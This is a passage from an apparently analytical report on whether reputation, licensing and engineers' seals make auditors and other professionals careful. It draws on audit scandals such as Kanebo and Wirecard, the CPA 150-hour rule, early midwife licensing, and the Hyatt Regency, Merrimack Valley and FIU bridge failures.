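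The Houston office may have been an exception. Dyck and colleagues cite Krishnan and Visvanathan (2009), who found more manipulated earnings among the office's clients than among those of rival offices in the city. Dyck and colleagues found no such difference across Texas, but a problem in one office could easily go undetected in a statewide comparison.

Andersen, the firm that investors and prosecutors punished most severely, seems to have been about as good as its competitors. Eisenberg and Macey found little evidence that the largest firms competed on quality. A company that left Andersen for another large firm probably gained a more respectable name on its audit report, but not necessarily a better audit.

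### ChuoAoyama and the Kanebo fraud

ChuoAoyama was one of Japan's four largest audit firms and the Japanese affiliate of PwC. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics and textile company, overstated its profits by about 200bn yen ($1.9bn) over five years, partly by leaving 14 struggling subsidiaries out of its accounts. The fraud began to emerge in 2004. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in 2005 and indicted three of its auditors, who later admitted helping with the fraud.

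In May 2006, Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audits for two months from 1 July. Many people had expected a modest fine. PwC then split the business. A small new firm, Aarata, took selected staff and important clients such as Sony and Toyota, and the rest of ChuoAoyama reopened in September under the name Misuzu.

Murase, Numata and Takeda (2013), in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, traced where the listed clients went.

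| New auditor | ChuoAoyama's clients, spring 2006 to spring 2007 | Misuzu's clients, spring 2007 to spring 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuzu | 541 (66%) | – |
| Aarata | 71 (9%) | 9 (2%) |
| Another of the largest firms | 138 (17%) | 438 (77%) |
| A smaller firm | 65 (8%) | 120 (21%) |

A quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients therefore left PwC's Japanese firms altogether while Misuzu was still in business. Skinner and Srinivasan found a similar share among companies on the two main sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In a normal year, only about 1 per cent of the other large firms' clients changed auditor.

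The companies that left were mostly those with the most to gain from trustworthy accounts. Larger companies were more likely to leave, and so were those whose share price depended heavily on future growth, which outsiders find hard to judge. Companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder tended to stay. Skinner and Srinivasan compared the signatures on audit reports before and after the change. None of the clients that went to a rival in 2006 kept the same partner, so they weren't following their old audit team to a new employer.

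This is strong evidence that companies will leave a disgraced auditor even when legal damages hardly matter. But the suspension both informed clients about ChuoAoyama's work and forced them to look for at least a temporary replacement, because Japanese law requires a company to have an auditor at all times. They could then stay with the new firm at little extra cost. Before the suspension, ChuoAoyama had kept nearly all its clients. It audited 471 companies in Skinner and Srinivasan's sample in the year when the fraud emerged and 469 in the following year, when prosecutors arrested its auditors. Of the 155 companies in the sample that then chose a new auditor (counting Aarata as new), only ten did so before the regulator announced the suspension.

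Investors also reacted mildly. Skinner and Srinivasan found that shares in ChuoAoyama's clients fell by about 0.15 per cent a day around eleven events between 2004 and 2006, a fall close to what chance could produce. The news came out slowly, so the study could have missed a larger fall spread over many months. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) did find a significant fall in the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients, and a smaller one for clients of the other three large firms.

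The fall at the other firms' clients is a problem for the idea that reputation rewards careful auditors. A careful auditor gains from a rival's scandal if investors come to trust it more, but loses if they become suspicious of all large auditors. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* reports that ChuoAoyama's failure in Japan lowered the value of American companies that PwC and the other Big Four firms audited. PwC therefore had a good reason to act quickly in Japan.

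In December 2006 accounting irregularities came to light at another Misuzu client, the brokerage Nikko Cordial. PwC announced in February 2007 that Misuzu would close, and Misuzu stopped work that July. No client in Skinner and Srinivasan's sample had left between the end of the suspension and the Nikko scandal, so the clients that stayed apparently expected Misuzu to survive. Many companies that moved after the announcement kept their old audit partner, who had joined the same new firm, so they seem to have wanted continuity more than a better audit.

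### Two German scandals

The cases of KPMG and EY in Germany give a better idea of what clients do when no regulator has suspended their auditor. German law caps the damages auditors have to pay at fairly low amounts, so insurance plays only a small part.

KPMG had approved the accounts of ComROAD, a technology company, from 1998 to 2000. It resigned in February 2002, and a special audit then found that much of the company's revenue came from fictitious business with a sham firm in Asia. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that shares in KPMG's other clients fell by 3 per cent around news of the scandal. The fall was larger for companies that probably had more need of a good audit. KPMG also lost twice as many clients in 2002 as it had on average in previous years.

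Most of the clients that left were small and had recently gone public, like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have pushed some of them out to avoid another scandal. The fall in share prices is therefore better evidence of a lost reputation than the number of departures.

EY (formerly Ernst & Young) had audited the payments company Wirecard since 2009. The *Financial Times* reported inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts in 2015 and further allegations in 2019, but EY did not refuse to approve the accounts until June 2020, when it could find no evidence of the €1.9bn supposedly held in trust accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

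Koch and Großeastroth (2022), in *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers*, followed 90 of Germany's largest listed companies until September 2022. In the second year after the Wirecard scandal, EY lost eight of them as clients, a third of those it audited, and won none. They also cite a magazine survey in which 40 per cent of executives said they would not hire EY in future. Some of the eight might have left anyway, because European law makes listed companies change their audit firm periodically, but that doesn't explain why EY won none of the companies that other firms lost.

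Auditors therefore do lose clients over large scandals, even without much legal liability or an official suspension. Ordinary audit failures may not have this effect. Skinner and Srinivasan cite Lennox (1999), which found that clients generally stayed with their auditor after British audit failures between 1987 and 1994.

### Colleagues who had no part in the failure

When clients abandon a firm, they also punish its other partners and staff, most of whom never worked on the failed audit. A Chinese case shows how long this can last. In 2000 Zhongtianqin audited more listed companies than any other firm in China. The following year, one of its clients, Yinguangxia, turned out to have invented 745m yuan of profit. The Ministry of Finance suspended Zhongtianqin's licence, and the firm collapsed. The two partners who had signed the accounts could no longer practise, but the other 17 were free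 to work elsewhere.

Only five of these 17 (29 per cent) still audited listed companies in 2009, compared with 69 of 138 partners (50 per cent) from other large firms. The difference could be due to the loss of their firm rather than damage to their own reputations. However, Zhongtianqin had been created by a merger only a year before the scandal, and its two halves still operated separately. None of the six remaining partners from the half that had audited Yinguangxia still had listed clients in 2009, compared with five of the 11 from the other half, which is close to the rate at other firms. The numbers are very small, but the scandal seems to have mainly hurt the guilty partners' closest colleagues.

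The risk of losing the firm's reputation could make audits better if partners foresaw it and checked one another's work. But when a firm does lose its reputation, most of its employees are penalised for something they could not have prevented. A junior accountant at Andersen in Boston had no way of knowing what the Houston office was doing for Enron.

### Whether the fear of scandal makes auditors careful beforehand

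All these studies start when a failure became public. They show that losing a reputation is expensive, but not whether the fear of losing it had made auditors work harder beforehand, as deterrence requires.

Both firms that collapsed had earlier warnings. Andersen had already been through the Waste Management case, and ChuoAoyama or its predecessor had audited three other companies involved in accounting frauds before Kanebo. Either the firms did not take enough extra care after these warnings, or they could not make all their partners do so.

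Andersen's case suggests why that might be hard. Enron provided about 1 per cent of the firm's revenue. If Andersen had to choose between losing Enron and risking the whole firm, it should have refused to approve Enron's accounts once the chance of ruin exceeded about one in a hundred. But Eisenberg and Macey note that the partner in charge spent all his working time on Enron, so losing the client could have ended his career. They also say Andersen apparently removed a partner, Carl Bass, from its group of technical experts after he tried to correct errors in Enron's reporting. A firm's reputation can protect investors only if people who put the firm's interests first can overrule the partner who depends on the client.

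Fraud is also hard to discover. By comparing Andersen's closely watched former clients with other companies, Dyck and colleagues estimate that in normal times only about a third of frauds are ever detected. This is an upper limit, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some. An auditor who lets a fraud pass therefore has at least a two-in-three chance of keeping its good name. (The calculation depends on Andersen's clients having been no more fraudulent than others to begin with, which is one reason the researchers tested that so thoroughly.)

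A more direct test is to compare large audit firms with small ones. Large firms have more reputation to lose, so if the theory is right, they should do better audits. Semba and Kato (2018), in *Does Big N matter for audit quality?*, made this comparison using Japanese data from 2001 to 2011, with five measures of audit quality and matched samples of similar companies. They found no difference, either before Misuzu closed or after. They would also have found no difference if the scandal had made all firms more careful by the same amount, and the usual measures of audit quality could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, the result doesn't support the theory, even though Japan is the country where reputation should matter most.

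The evidence that audit firms respond after a scandal is better. KPMG announced that it would re-examine the accounts of all its clients in the same stock-market segment as ComROAD. PwC sent senior auditors from the United States and Britain to improve ChuoAoyama's work. The firms that took over Andersen's clients seem to have insisted on cautious accounts. But some of these improvements may have been temporary. American auditors became more willing to warn of bankruptcy after Enron, and that change faded within a few years.

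### Too few firms to close another

A penalty that destroys an audit firm also leaves companies with fewer auditors to choose from. Andersen's collapse left four international firms large enough to audit most multinational companies. In Japan, Misuzu's closure reduced the number of large audit firms from four to three. Smaller firms took some of the work, and Murase and colleagues found that these firms' share of listed clients rose from 17 per cent in 2006 to 23 per cent in 2008.

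Japan's audit market struggled to cope with even a two-month suspension of ChuoAoyama. The Financial Services Agency admitted that some of the firm's clients might not find a temporary auditor, and it seems not to have enforced the rule requiring one. In Skinner and Srinivasan's sample, 99 companies went without an auditor until the firm reopened. Closing one of the remaining firms would cause far more disruption, so a regulator has good reason to avoid it. If audit firms realise this, they have less to fear from a scandal.

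Regulators have since chosen penalties that leave the firm in business. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and other public-interest clients, but let it keep its existing clients. In 2024 Chinese regulators fined PwC's mainland firm 441m yuan over its audits of the property developer Evergrande and suspended it for six months, three times as long as ChuoAoyama's suspension. Several large clients, including Bank of China, had already left, perhaps as much to avoid the expected suspension as because they doubted PwC's work. China could be stricter because domestic firms audit most of its listed companies. A country that relies on the Big Four for nearly all its large audits would find that harder.

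## Whether licensing requirements raise the quality of professionals

Regulators could suspend ChuoAoyama and PwC's Chinese firm because firms need official permission to audit listed companies. Individual reviewers need permission too. In the United States, only a certified public accountant (CPA) can approve a public company's accounts. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that licensing laws cover nearly 30 per cent of American workers. More than 1,100 occupations need a licence in at least one state, including interior designers and people who shampoo hair in salons.

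### How a licence could raise or lower quality

Entry requirements can raise quality through selection and training. An exam keeps out people who know too little, and compulsory courses teach something to those who get in. Courses can also select indirectly. If studying is easier for able people, requiring an extra year should put off weaker candidates the most.

A licence also gives its holder something to lose. Because the law excludes unlicensed competitors, licensed professionals can earn more than they would in a job open to anyone. Suppose an auditor with 20 years left to work earns $40,000 a year more than in the next best job. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the licence is worth about $500,000 today. If one missed error in 50 led the authorities to withdraw it, each miss would cost the auditor an expected $10,000, as much as the damages in the earlier lawsuit example. If the licence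 added only $4,000 a year, the expected loss would be $1,000. Restricting entry may therefore make professionals more careful even if meeting the entry requirements teaches them nothing.

But licensing can also lower quality. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that professions use it to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes, and a professional with few competitors has less need to please clients. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, add that higher prices may drive customers to cheaper and worse substitutes. Suppose midwives attend 10,000 births and 1 per cent of the mothers die. A licensing law cuts the death rate among mothers they attend to 0.7 per cent, but a fifth of mothers can no longer afford a midwife and turn to an untrained neighbour, with whom 2 per cent die. Total deaths fall only from 100 to 96.

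Public companies can't replace their auditors with untrained people, so a shortage of accountants would probably mean higher fees, or auditors with less time for each client. Long training may also deter able graduates in particular, because they give up a higher salary to spend another year at university.

### The 150-hour rule for American accountants

The most relevant evidence for reviewers concerns a rule that raised the university coursework required of future CPAs from 120 semester hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year. Members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) voted for the requirement in 1988, and the institute said it would improve the quality of CPAs' work. Florida had already adopted it in 1983, most states followed after the vote, and Colorado was among the last to enforce it, in 2015.

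Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used these different dates to compare accountants who had to meet the rule with those who didn't. The working-paper version (2021) describes the data in detail. In counts by university from 1984 to 2004, the number of first-time exam candidates fell by about 15 per cent once the rule applied. It had risen by 21 per cent the year before, as students hurried to qualify under the old requirement.

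The decline in candidates included strong ones as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts of the exam at one sitting fell by 10 per cent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who failed everything would not have become accountants anyway, so losing them did not improve the profession, although it did raise the pass rate. In the raw averages, the share of candidates who passed everything rose from 16 to 17 per cent, while the number who did so at a typical university fell from 3.75 to 2.87 per sitting.

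The students who left may have lacked money rather than ability. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, reports that entry fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others and links the difference to family income and the availability of financial aid.

To see whether those who did qualify were better accountants, Barrios collected the online CVs of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states and compared accountants who had met the rule with others of the same sex who started work in the same year. Those who had met the rule took about as long to win promotion or become a partner, and stayed about as long with each employer. They were no more likely to remain in public accounting, although supporters of the rule had hoped they would be. The extra courses were also supposed to improve accountants' writing, but Barrios found no difference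 in how readable their job descriptions were.

These are measures of careers, and an accountant can have a good career without finding many errors. Promotion is an especially awkward measure because it depends on how an accountant compares with colleagues. If the rule had improved every new accountant in Florida equally, firms there might still have promoted the same share of them at the same speed. Barrios replies that good accountants can move if their firm is slow to promote them, but other firms in Florida would have had equally good applicants. In the data, accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster, so promotion isn't random, although employers may simply favour the degree.

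The results also do not rule out small effects, because Barrios chose the sample size to detect changes of 10 to 25 per cent. An earlier draft of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants subject to the rule left public accounting faster than others, but later versions found similar rates. No version found the improvement that the AICPA had promised.

One reason may be that the rule set few requirements for what to study. Most states did not require any more accounting courses than before, so a student could fill the fifth year with almost anything. In Oklahoma, a bill that required graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, and passed once it was reworded to allow other courses.

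### How states changed the rule in 2025 and 2026

The profession has since retreated from the 150-hour rule because too few people want to become accountants. Ohio and Virginia were the first states to pass laws allowing a shorter course of study, according to Accounting Today's *States move beyond the 150-hour rule*. In 2025 the AICPA and the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) added a similar route to the model law that states copy. All the routes that the model law now recognises include the CPA exam (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*).

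| Route | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | Master's degree in accounting | One year |
| Traditional | Bachelor's degree plus 30 semester hours | One year |
| New | Bachelor's degree | Two years |

About 43 states had followed by late May 2026, counting three whose governors had yet to sign the bill, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths*. The older routes generally remain open. In Maryland, for example, candidates can choose the new route from October 2026 (Slack-Jorgensen, *Maryland Expands CPA Licensure Pathways in Push to Address Talent Shortage*, 2026).

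The change replaces a year in the classroom with a year at work, so it is more a test of one kind of training against another than of a lower standard. When the AICPA and NASBA approved the model law in May 2025, they were still discussing a wide-ranging study, according to NASBA (2025). The number of candidates could change quickly, but any effect on audits will take years to measure, because a student who graduated in 2025 needs until 2027 to gain the required experience, and restatements take even longer to appear. Researchers will also have a worse comparison group than Barrios had, since nearly all states changed their rules within about two years.

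### Midwives in the early twentieth century

The best evidence that licensing can work comes from American midwives in the early twentieth century, most of whom had no formal training. Around 1900, American women usually gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife. Childbed fever, an infection that attendants could spread with unwashed hands, caused nearly half of all deaths related to childbirth. Between 1900 and 1940, twenty-two states began to require midwives to hold a licence.

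Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths after these laws with the change in states that kept their rules. The laws reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Before the laws, deaths had not been falling faster in the states that adopted them. To check whether hygiene was improving for other reasons, the researchers looked at tetanus and at blood infections unrelated to childbirth. Neither declined after the laws.

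Misreporting is unlikely to explain the result. Midwives who could lose their licences might have been tempted to hide deaths, and doctors and midwives did sometimes record childbed fever as another illness to avoid blame. But recorded deaths from the most likely alternatives, such as peritonitis and kidney disease, did not rise after the licensing laws.

The effect is large given how few births midwives attended. They attended about 40 per cent before the First World War, which implies that deaths among their own patients fell by around 18 per cent. By 1935 they attended only about 13 per cent, yet the estimated effect for the years after 1919 was still about 6 per cent. At the 1935 share, deaths among midwives' patients would have had to fall by almost half. A fall that large is possible, since a Swedish study by Högberg found that trained midwives reduced maternal deaths from causes other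 than infection by 46 per cent, but its size suggests that the true effect in later years may have been smaller.

States set very different requirements. The table shows the study's estimates, converted into percentages, for the 18 states with data from before and after the law.

| What midwives had to do | States | Change in maternal deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Receive basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 8 | −5% |
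| Pass an exam | 5 | −5% |
| Graduate from a school of midwifery | 5 | −13% |

Even brief instruction seems to have saved lives. It consisted mainly of simple rules about cleanliness and a list of things to avoid, such as internal examinations. The estimated effect of midwifery schools is larger, but too imprecise to show that they did better than a few lessons.

Deaths from causes other than childbed fever also fell, by about 7 per cent. Anderson and colleagues suggest that licensed midwives could recognise a complication and call a doctor in time. Recognising complications is the part of a midwife's work that most resembles reviewing, and exams covered it. For example, one in Wisconsin included a question on how to tell whether the baby was in a normal position.

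Modern midwifery laws have had a different effect. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses, with little sign of any change in the health of mothers or babies. The licences gave women more choice of attendant, and most of those who used that choice had low-risk pregnancies.

### Dentists, teachers and home repairs

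Studies of other occupations have mostly compared stricter rules with looser ones. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), as described by Anderson and colleagues, examined the teeth of new US Air Force recruits. Recruits from the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than recruits from other states, but basic dental treatment cost more in those strict states. Carroll and Gaston (1981) found much the same among naval recruits. Both studies compared states rather than following a change in the law, and people's teeth also depend on their diet.

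Larsen (2015), cited by Farronato and colleagues, found that stricter licensing of teachers was associated with some improvement in quality, mainly in high-income areas. Richer districts may be better able to attract good candidates when there are fewer to choose from. The trade-off is clearer in child care, where Hotz and Xiao (2011), cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that regulation reduced the number of centres but improved their service.

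Farronato and colleagues studied data on more than a million requests for work on an online platform where people hire electricians, decorators and other tradespeople. Tradespeople could upload a licence, and the platform usually took a few days to check it before showing customers a badge. The delay didn't depend on how good the tradesperson was, so a jump in hiring when the badge appeared would have shown that customers cared about it. Hiring didn't jump when the badge appeared, although it did rise after a tradesperson's first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 per cent of customers named the licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

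Customers who ignore licences might still benefit from the laws, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations by how much training and other preparation a licence required. Where requirements were stricter, jobs drew fewer bids and prices were higher. Customers' ratings were no better, and customers were no more likely to use the platform again. The researchers controlled for details of each job, such as the size of the house, but states with strict rules may differ in other ways. Blair and Fisher found in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* that tradespeople on a similar marketplace accepted fewer of the jobs on offer when the state required a licence for the work.

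Customer ratings are a poor measure of the harm that licensing is meant to prevent. A customer can see crooked tiles but not bad wiring behind a wall, and Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss rare disasters and harm to other people. The same problem limits how far their findings apply to professional reviewers. Customer reviews might replace licences for decorators, but investors can seldom tell a careless audit from a careful one.

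### Where stricter entry rules are likely to help

Licensing saved lives by requiring midwives who had never learned basic hygiene to learn it, in a job where a single mistake could kill. The 150-hour rule, by contrast, added a year of loosely defined study for accountants who already had to pass a demanding exam. The first requirement a state imposes excludes or trains the least competent people, so the next one improves quality less. The cost doesn't fall in the same way, because a fifth year of university is about as expensive as the fourth.

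Other research fits this explanation. Farronato and colleagues list studies in which stricter rules for electricians, building contractors and doctors brought no improvement or made the service worse. But the contrast may partly reflect what researchers could measure. A mother's death is unmistakable, and usually only one attendant was responsible for her care. Nobody has comparable data on the errors that individual accountants overlook, so a modest benefit from the 150-hour rule could have gone unnoticed.

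Almost all these studies test the requirements for getting a licence. They provide very little evidence about the threat of losing it, which is the part of licensing most likely to affect how carefully a qualified reviewer works. That threat also matters for engineers who put their seal on a design. The midwifery study comes closest to testing it. Maternal deaths fell by about 9 per cent in towns and cities, where officials reputedly enforced the laws more strictly, and by a statistically insignificant 4 per cent elsewhere. But enforcement included stopping unlicensed women from practising, so the difference can't show whether licensed midwives were more careful for fear of losing their licences.

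Barrios's comparison would also have largely missed such an effect. If the shortage of new accountants made a CPA licence more valuable, accountants who had qualified under the old rule also had more to lose. Both groups could have become more careful without any difference appearing between their careers.

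## The engineer's seal and personal responsibility for a design

Engineers put their own seal on each design they approve, so the threat of losing a licence attaches to particular pieces of their work.

### What a seal commits the engineer to

In *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, describes how people become professional engineers. Candidates need a four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme and must pass an exam on the fundamentals. They then work for four years under a licensed engineer and take a second exam, on engineering practice. Each state issues its own licences, but the requirements are similar. Licence holders must put public safety first and work only in fields where they are competent.

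An engineer who seals a drawing becomes personally accountable for it and confirms having been in "responsible charge" of the work. Responsible charge is the degree of control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions, including those made by people the engineer supervises. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), Florida requires the engineer of record, who is accountable for the whole design, to personally make any decision that could affect public safety, or to review and approve it before anyone carries it out. An engineer who seals a stranger's finished drawings therefore breaks the rule, even if the drawings are sound.

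The engineer in charge reviews junior colleagues' work but is also responsible for the design, so the review isn't independent. For unusual structures, some authorities also require a second firm to check the design and seal its own certificate.

State boards can reprimand engineers or take away their licences. Lampkin (2022) posted two Florida notices on the same day. One engineer received a reprimand for negligence, and the other gave up his licence and waived the right to apply for a new one. The case numbers suggest that the board opened the cases in 2020 and 2018, so a penalty can take two to four years.

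A seal proves little if nobody checks who used it. ENR's *Florida Board*, a trade magazine article, reports an allegation by Florida's engineering board that a man with no engineering degree forged his dead father's signature hundreds of times and used his father's seal to approve building inspections. One allegation can't show how common improper sealing is. Counts of disciplined engineers would be a poor guide too, because boards depend heavily on complaints, and an increase could mean more misconduct or better enforcement.

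### Work that needs no seal

States require seals on plans for bridges, roads, tunnels, dams and building structures. But 53 states and territories allow some engineering without a licence, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The exemptions cover work for industrial companies, manufacturers, utilities and transport companies, and some federal work, according to NCEES, the council that runs the licensing exams. These employers still have some reason to check designs, since they may have to pay if a machine or pipeline fails.

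Estimates differ on how many states exempt utilities. The NTSB counts 34 in the corrected version of its Merrimack Valley report, and NSPE (2020) gives an earlier NTSB figure of 31 for gas pipelines. NSPE itself found only 16 states with exemptions for public utilities. The counts may differ because some include laws that exempt industry in general without mentioning utilities.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

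On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed during a dance and killed 114 people. The engineers' drawings showed long steel rods that ran from the ceiling, through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway, to the second-floor walkway. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the ceiling and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

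The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. In the original design, the two walkways were like two people each holding on to the same rope. In the new one, the second person held on to the first person's legs, so the first person's grip had to support both.

The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that investigated the collapse, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength the city's building code required. The connection the builders installed was about half as strong as the original. The engineering firm had reviewed the fabricator's drawings and returned them with its stamp, but nobody had calculated whether the new connection could carry the load.

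The engineers argued that fabricators customarily took responsibility for designing such connections. Missouri's licensing board rejected this argument and revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer of record in 1986. An appeal court upheld the decision two years later. Nobody had done the calculation, even though the seal made it clear who was responsible for the design.

### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

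On 13 September 2018, a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Valves called regulators controlled how much high-pressure gas entered the low-pressure network that supplied homes. The regulators measured the network's pressure through small pipes, or sensing lines, still attached to the old main. When the crew cut off the old main, the pressure in it fell. The regulators opened fully, as they would if the network were short of gas, and high-pressure gas flowed into homes. The explosions and fires killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

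The crew had followed its instructions, which left out the step of moving the sensing lines. An engineer who did not yet have a licence had prepared the instructions. His supervisor, the manager of field engineering and the director of field engineering all had to sign off on the project, and the supervisor and the director were licensed. But Massachusetts exempted utilities, so nobody had to seal the plans, and neither licensed engineer was in responsible charge. All three told the NTSB that they had not examined every step.

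In a separate review, the company's engineers and construction staff went through the plans together. The department that maintained the sensing lines took no part because its signature was optional. After the first review, a construction leader emailed that department about moving the lines. He still signed the second one, although the plans didn't mention the move.

The NTSB concluded that a thorough review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. In November 2018 it recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption, and on 31 December the governor signed a law ending it. The NTSB later urged the other states with exemptions to require a seal for gas projects. NCEES and NSPE, which gave the NTSB its information about exemptions, also support tighter rules, though both have an interest in more work requiring a licence.

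The accident is weaker evidence for seals than the NTSB's recommendation suggests. Two licensed engineers did approve the project. The company's electronic maps did not show where the sensing lines were, so an engineer who relied on those maps could have sealed the same faulty plans. But a seal would have required one engineer to take charge of the details, whereas the director said he expected the people below him to make sure the plans were safe.

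Other safeguards would have depended less on a diligent reviewer. The company had warned its staff in 2015 that a broken or blocked sensing line could cause a catastrophe, and an almost identical accident had happened in El Paso in 1977. The NTSB concluded that a formal analysis of how the system could fail would have identified the danger. It also recommended that gas networks have protection that a single mistake can't disable.

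After the accident, the company began to require seals on complex projects, such as those that change the pressure in the network. It exempted much routine work, because sealing every standard design would have delayed the new policy. The exemption also gives engineers more time for the plans they do seal, but it only helps if the company can tell in advance which jobs are dangerous. The director had considered work like the Lawrence job routine.

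### The bridge at Florida International University

The pedestrian bridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami had the independent check that Florida required for an unusual design. On 15 March 2018, while the bridge was under construction, its 174-foot main span fell onto the road below and killed six people.

The joint that failed was at the north end, where a sloping concrete strut met the deck. The strut pushed outwards as well as down, so the joint needed enough steel to stop it from sliding. According to the NTSB, the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, miscalculated both the load on the joint and its strength.

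Florida's rules called for a second firm to verify the design with its own methods, not just check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to give this job to another of its own offices. After the state transport department insisted on an outside firm, FIGG asked for bids. The NTSB used emails and contracts to trace the events that followed.

| | Louis Berger's original offer | What it agreed to |
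|---|---|---|
| Fee | $110,000 | $61,000 |
| Time | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Work promised | Full independent review | The same |

Two competitors had bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort, but then accepted a lower fee. Louis Berger's engineer built a computer model of the finished bridge and calculated the forces in the struts, but did not check the joints or the stages of construction. The engineer later told investigators that the original suggestion had included analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money this would take. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract to reduce the work.

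Louis Berger nevertheless sent sealed letters certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met all requirements. In a statement published in ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse*, the NTSB's vice chairman said that the firm had cut its price to win the work and that the required checks were "completely lacking".

The firm wasn't qualified for this kind of review either. The transport department had turned down its application in 2013 because its engineers lacked the required experience with complex concrete bridges, but the department's website mistakenly listed it as qualified. FIGG relied on the website, and the department didn't check its records when the sealed letters arrived. The department had also let FIGG submit nearly finished plans for the span without the reviewer's comments.

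The cheap review was a bad bargain for the public. The six deaths alone cost $60m if each is given an invented value of $10m. Paying another $49,000 for the full review would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a collapse by more than about one in 1,200. The firms negotiating the fee had less reason than the public to spend the extra money, because they would bear only part of the harm. FIGG also chose the firm that checked its work, as a company chooses its auditor.

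### The cracks before the collapse

The bridge's engineers had another chance to prevent the deaths. Cracks appeared near the joint about three weeks before the collapse and grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG's engineers repeatedly told the builder and the authorities that the cracks were not a safety issue.

FIGG then decided to retighten the steel rods inside the sloping strut, hoping to return the bridge to an earlier condition. The strut met the deck at about 32 degrees, so each 100 tonnes of tension in a rod anchored below the joint would press the joint together with about 53 tonnes of force but push it sideways with about 85. The bridge collapsed just after workers retightened the rods.

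The NTSB considered this a change to the design, so another firm should have reviewed it and a licensed engineer should have sealed it. FIGG did not treat it as a change, and neither happened. The seal on the original drawings did not protect against a new decision made in a hurry.

The builder, the construction inspector, the university and the transport department also knew about the cracks. They all attended a meeting about the cracks on the morning of the collapse, but nobody closed the road. Giving one engineer responsibility for a design makes it clear who should act but may make other people less willing to question that engineer. The inspector had recommended monitoring the cracks and asked for the designer's analysis. The university had no licensed engineers on its staff and relied on the firms it had hired.

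### Whether licensing makes structures safer

Accident investigations can't show how often seals prevent failures. If an engineer finds a weak joint before sealing the plans, there is no collapse to investigate. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar work with and without a licensing requirement. That is hard for buildings and bridges because seals are required for them throughout the United States.

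The NTSB reviewed seven accidents before Merrimack Valley in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network. Seven of the eight accidents, including Merrimack Valley, happened in states that had an exemption for utilities in 2018. The other happened in Gary, Indiana, in 1969.

This is weak evidence against exemptions, because 35 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia had one in 2018. If the exemption made no difference and accidents were equally likely everywhere, one would expect five or six of the eight in those states, and seven or more would occur there by chance about a quarter of the time. The exempt states also include most of the largest ones, such as Texas and California, and their laws may have been different in the 1970s.

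A better study would count minor incidents, which are more common, and compare the change in Massachusetts after 2018 with the change in states that kept their exemptions. It would still have to account for the other reforms that followed the explosions. The company installed automatic pressure controls and monitoring equipment across its low-pressure networks, so a fall in incidents there would not show that seals had caused it.

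In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) combined state licensing laws with data from a large government survey and found that licensing had a small and often statistically insignificant effect on engineers' wages and hours worked. They suggest that regulation of engineers is too modest and diffuse to affect either.

Engineers have less to lose if a licence adds little to their pay, but the result bears only indirectly on safety. An average can also hide large differences among engineers. A mechanical engineer at an exempt manufacturer may never need a licence, while a structural engineer who runs a bridge-design firm could lose the whole business without one. Hur and colleagues did not measure errors or failures, so their study can't show whether licensed engineers check designs more carefully.

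### Personal declarations in New South Wales

In December 2018, cracks forced residents to leave Opal Tower, a new apartment block in Sydney. New South Wales responded with the Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020. Since July 2021, designers of apartment buildings in the state have had to register and declare that their main designs comply with the building code. Builders must declare that they have built what the designs show.

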